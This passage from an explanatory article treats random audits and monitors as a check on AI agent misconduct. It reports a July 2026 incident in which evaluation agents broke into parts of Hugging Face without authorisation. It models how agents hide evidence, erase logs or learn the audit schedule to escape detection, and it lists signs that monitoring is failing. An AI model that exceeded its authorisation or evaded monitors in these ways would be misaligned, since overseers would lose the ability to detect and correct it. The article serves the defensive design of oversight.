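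They find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if three conditions hold:

- Evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't learn in advance whether it will face an audit.
- The penalty can be larger than the loss of the reward for the task.

The necessary audit rate depends on the agent's best opportunity to hide. Let *g* be its gain from the violation, *k* the cost to it of a particular way of hiding, *q* the chance that an audit still detects the violation and *L* the penalty. An audit probability *a* deters the agent if the expected penalty, *aqL*, is at least the net gain, *g* − *k*, for every way of hiding. The company therefore needs

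*a* ≥ (*g* − *k*) / (*qL*)

for the way of hiding that makes the right-hand side largest.

Suppose an agent gains 10 units from a violation, and an audit detects an unhidden violation 80% of the time. Hiding it reduces the gain by 4 units and lowers detection to 20%. With a penalty of 300 units, deterring an agent that doesn't hide the violation requires an audit rate of about 4%, but deterring one that does requires 6/(0.2 × 300), or 10%. Raising the penalty to 3,000 would reduce that 10% to 1%. But if the agent could erase all the evidence for the same 4 units, audits would never detect the violation, so no audit rate or penalty would deter it. The company would have to protect the records, make hiding use up more of the gain, or reduce the gain itself, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping.

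A log that the agent can't edit deters misconduct better than extra audits of a log it can erase. Keeping the agent from knowing which cases will be audited also matters. If it can use resources to find out, the audit rate must stay above a certain minimum to deter it, however large the penalty.

Gans and Holden apply the model to a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's security evaluations broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Evidence of the main violation survived, but the agents expected at worst to be disqualified, and most of the tasks they discussed were ones no OpenAI model had solved. They would earn nothing by stopping, so they had little to lose by making an unauthorised attempt. The scoring method was also fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about.

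The model doesn't show that real agents weigh audits and penalties this way, and Gans and Holden note that a nominal penalty doesn't necessarily change an agent's preferences. A company that rents its agent from another developer may have no control over the penalty. For such a company, random review is mainly useful for measuring the rule's losses.

In the model, more auditing deters some violations but leads the remaining violators to hide more carefully, so audits can catch a smaller share of them. A lower detection rate among those violators doesn't mean the problem has gone away, as Market Business News notes in its account of the paper. Similarly, a rule that discards every unproved flag may lead a watched system to favour violations that are hard to prove. Giving every session some chance of review, including sessions the monitor never flagged, at least means that no kind of violation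 is certain to escape.

### Signs that the rule is failing

A company should decide before launch which results would make it change the rule.

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The random sample contains more violations than expected | The monitor can prove fewer true flags | Give unproved flags more reviews and measure *d* again |
| Proved violations become less frequent | Violations are rarer, or harder to flag or prove | Compare the random sample and plant new violations |
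| A reported incident turns out to have been an unproved flag | The rule blocked a serious case | Send all flags of that kind to reviewers while investigating |
| Reviewers miss planted violations | Fatigue, or too little evidence in the log | Shorten shifts, rotate reviewers or improve the records |
| Proved flags fill the audit budget | More violations, or more false proofs | Check a sample of the proofs and tighten the acceptance rule if *e* has risen |
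| Alerts stop arriving | The agents have improved, or the alert system has failed | Send a test flag through the whole system |

For example, if *d* is still 65%, random reviews in the running example would find 17 or more violations in a month by chance less than once every 50 months, so 17 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The company should investigate sooner if even one blocked flag turns out to be a serious theft.

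A fall in proved violations shows up sooner but is harder to interpret. If *d* dropped to 50%, reviewers would confirm about 135 proved violations a month instead of 175, but the same fall could occur because agents had become safer. That explanation is more plausible if the random sample also finds fewer violations. If the sample finds as many or more, the monitor has probably become worse at proving them.

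An absence of flags also needs checking. Help Net Security describes a case at OpenAI in which a monitor kept recording findings but no alerts reached a human. A daily test flag would expose such a failure if someone outside the system checked that it arrived.

When a company changes the model behind its agents, it should retest the rule before relying on it. In June, Help Net Security covered an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, and warned that a monitor may keep judging a new model by the old one's behaviour until someone updates the monitor's rules. The researchers also describe a slower decline, in which staff grant more and more exceptions and remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real.

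An evidence requirement makes staff more likely to remove a working check because they think it's useless. If the monitor can't prove any of the violations a check detects, reviewers never see them, and the check's record shows no confirmed violations. Before removing a check, the company should have people review a sample of its unproved flags.
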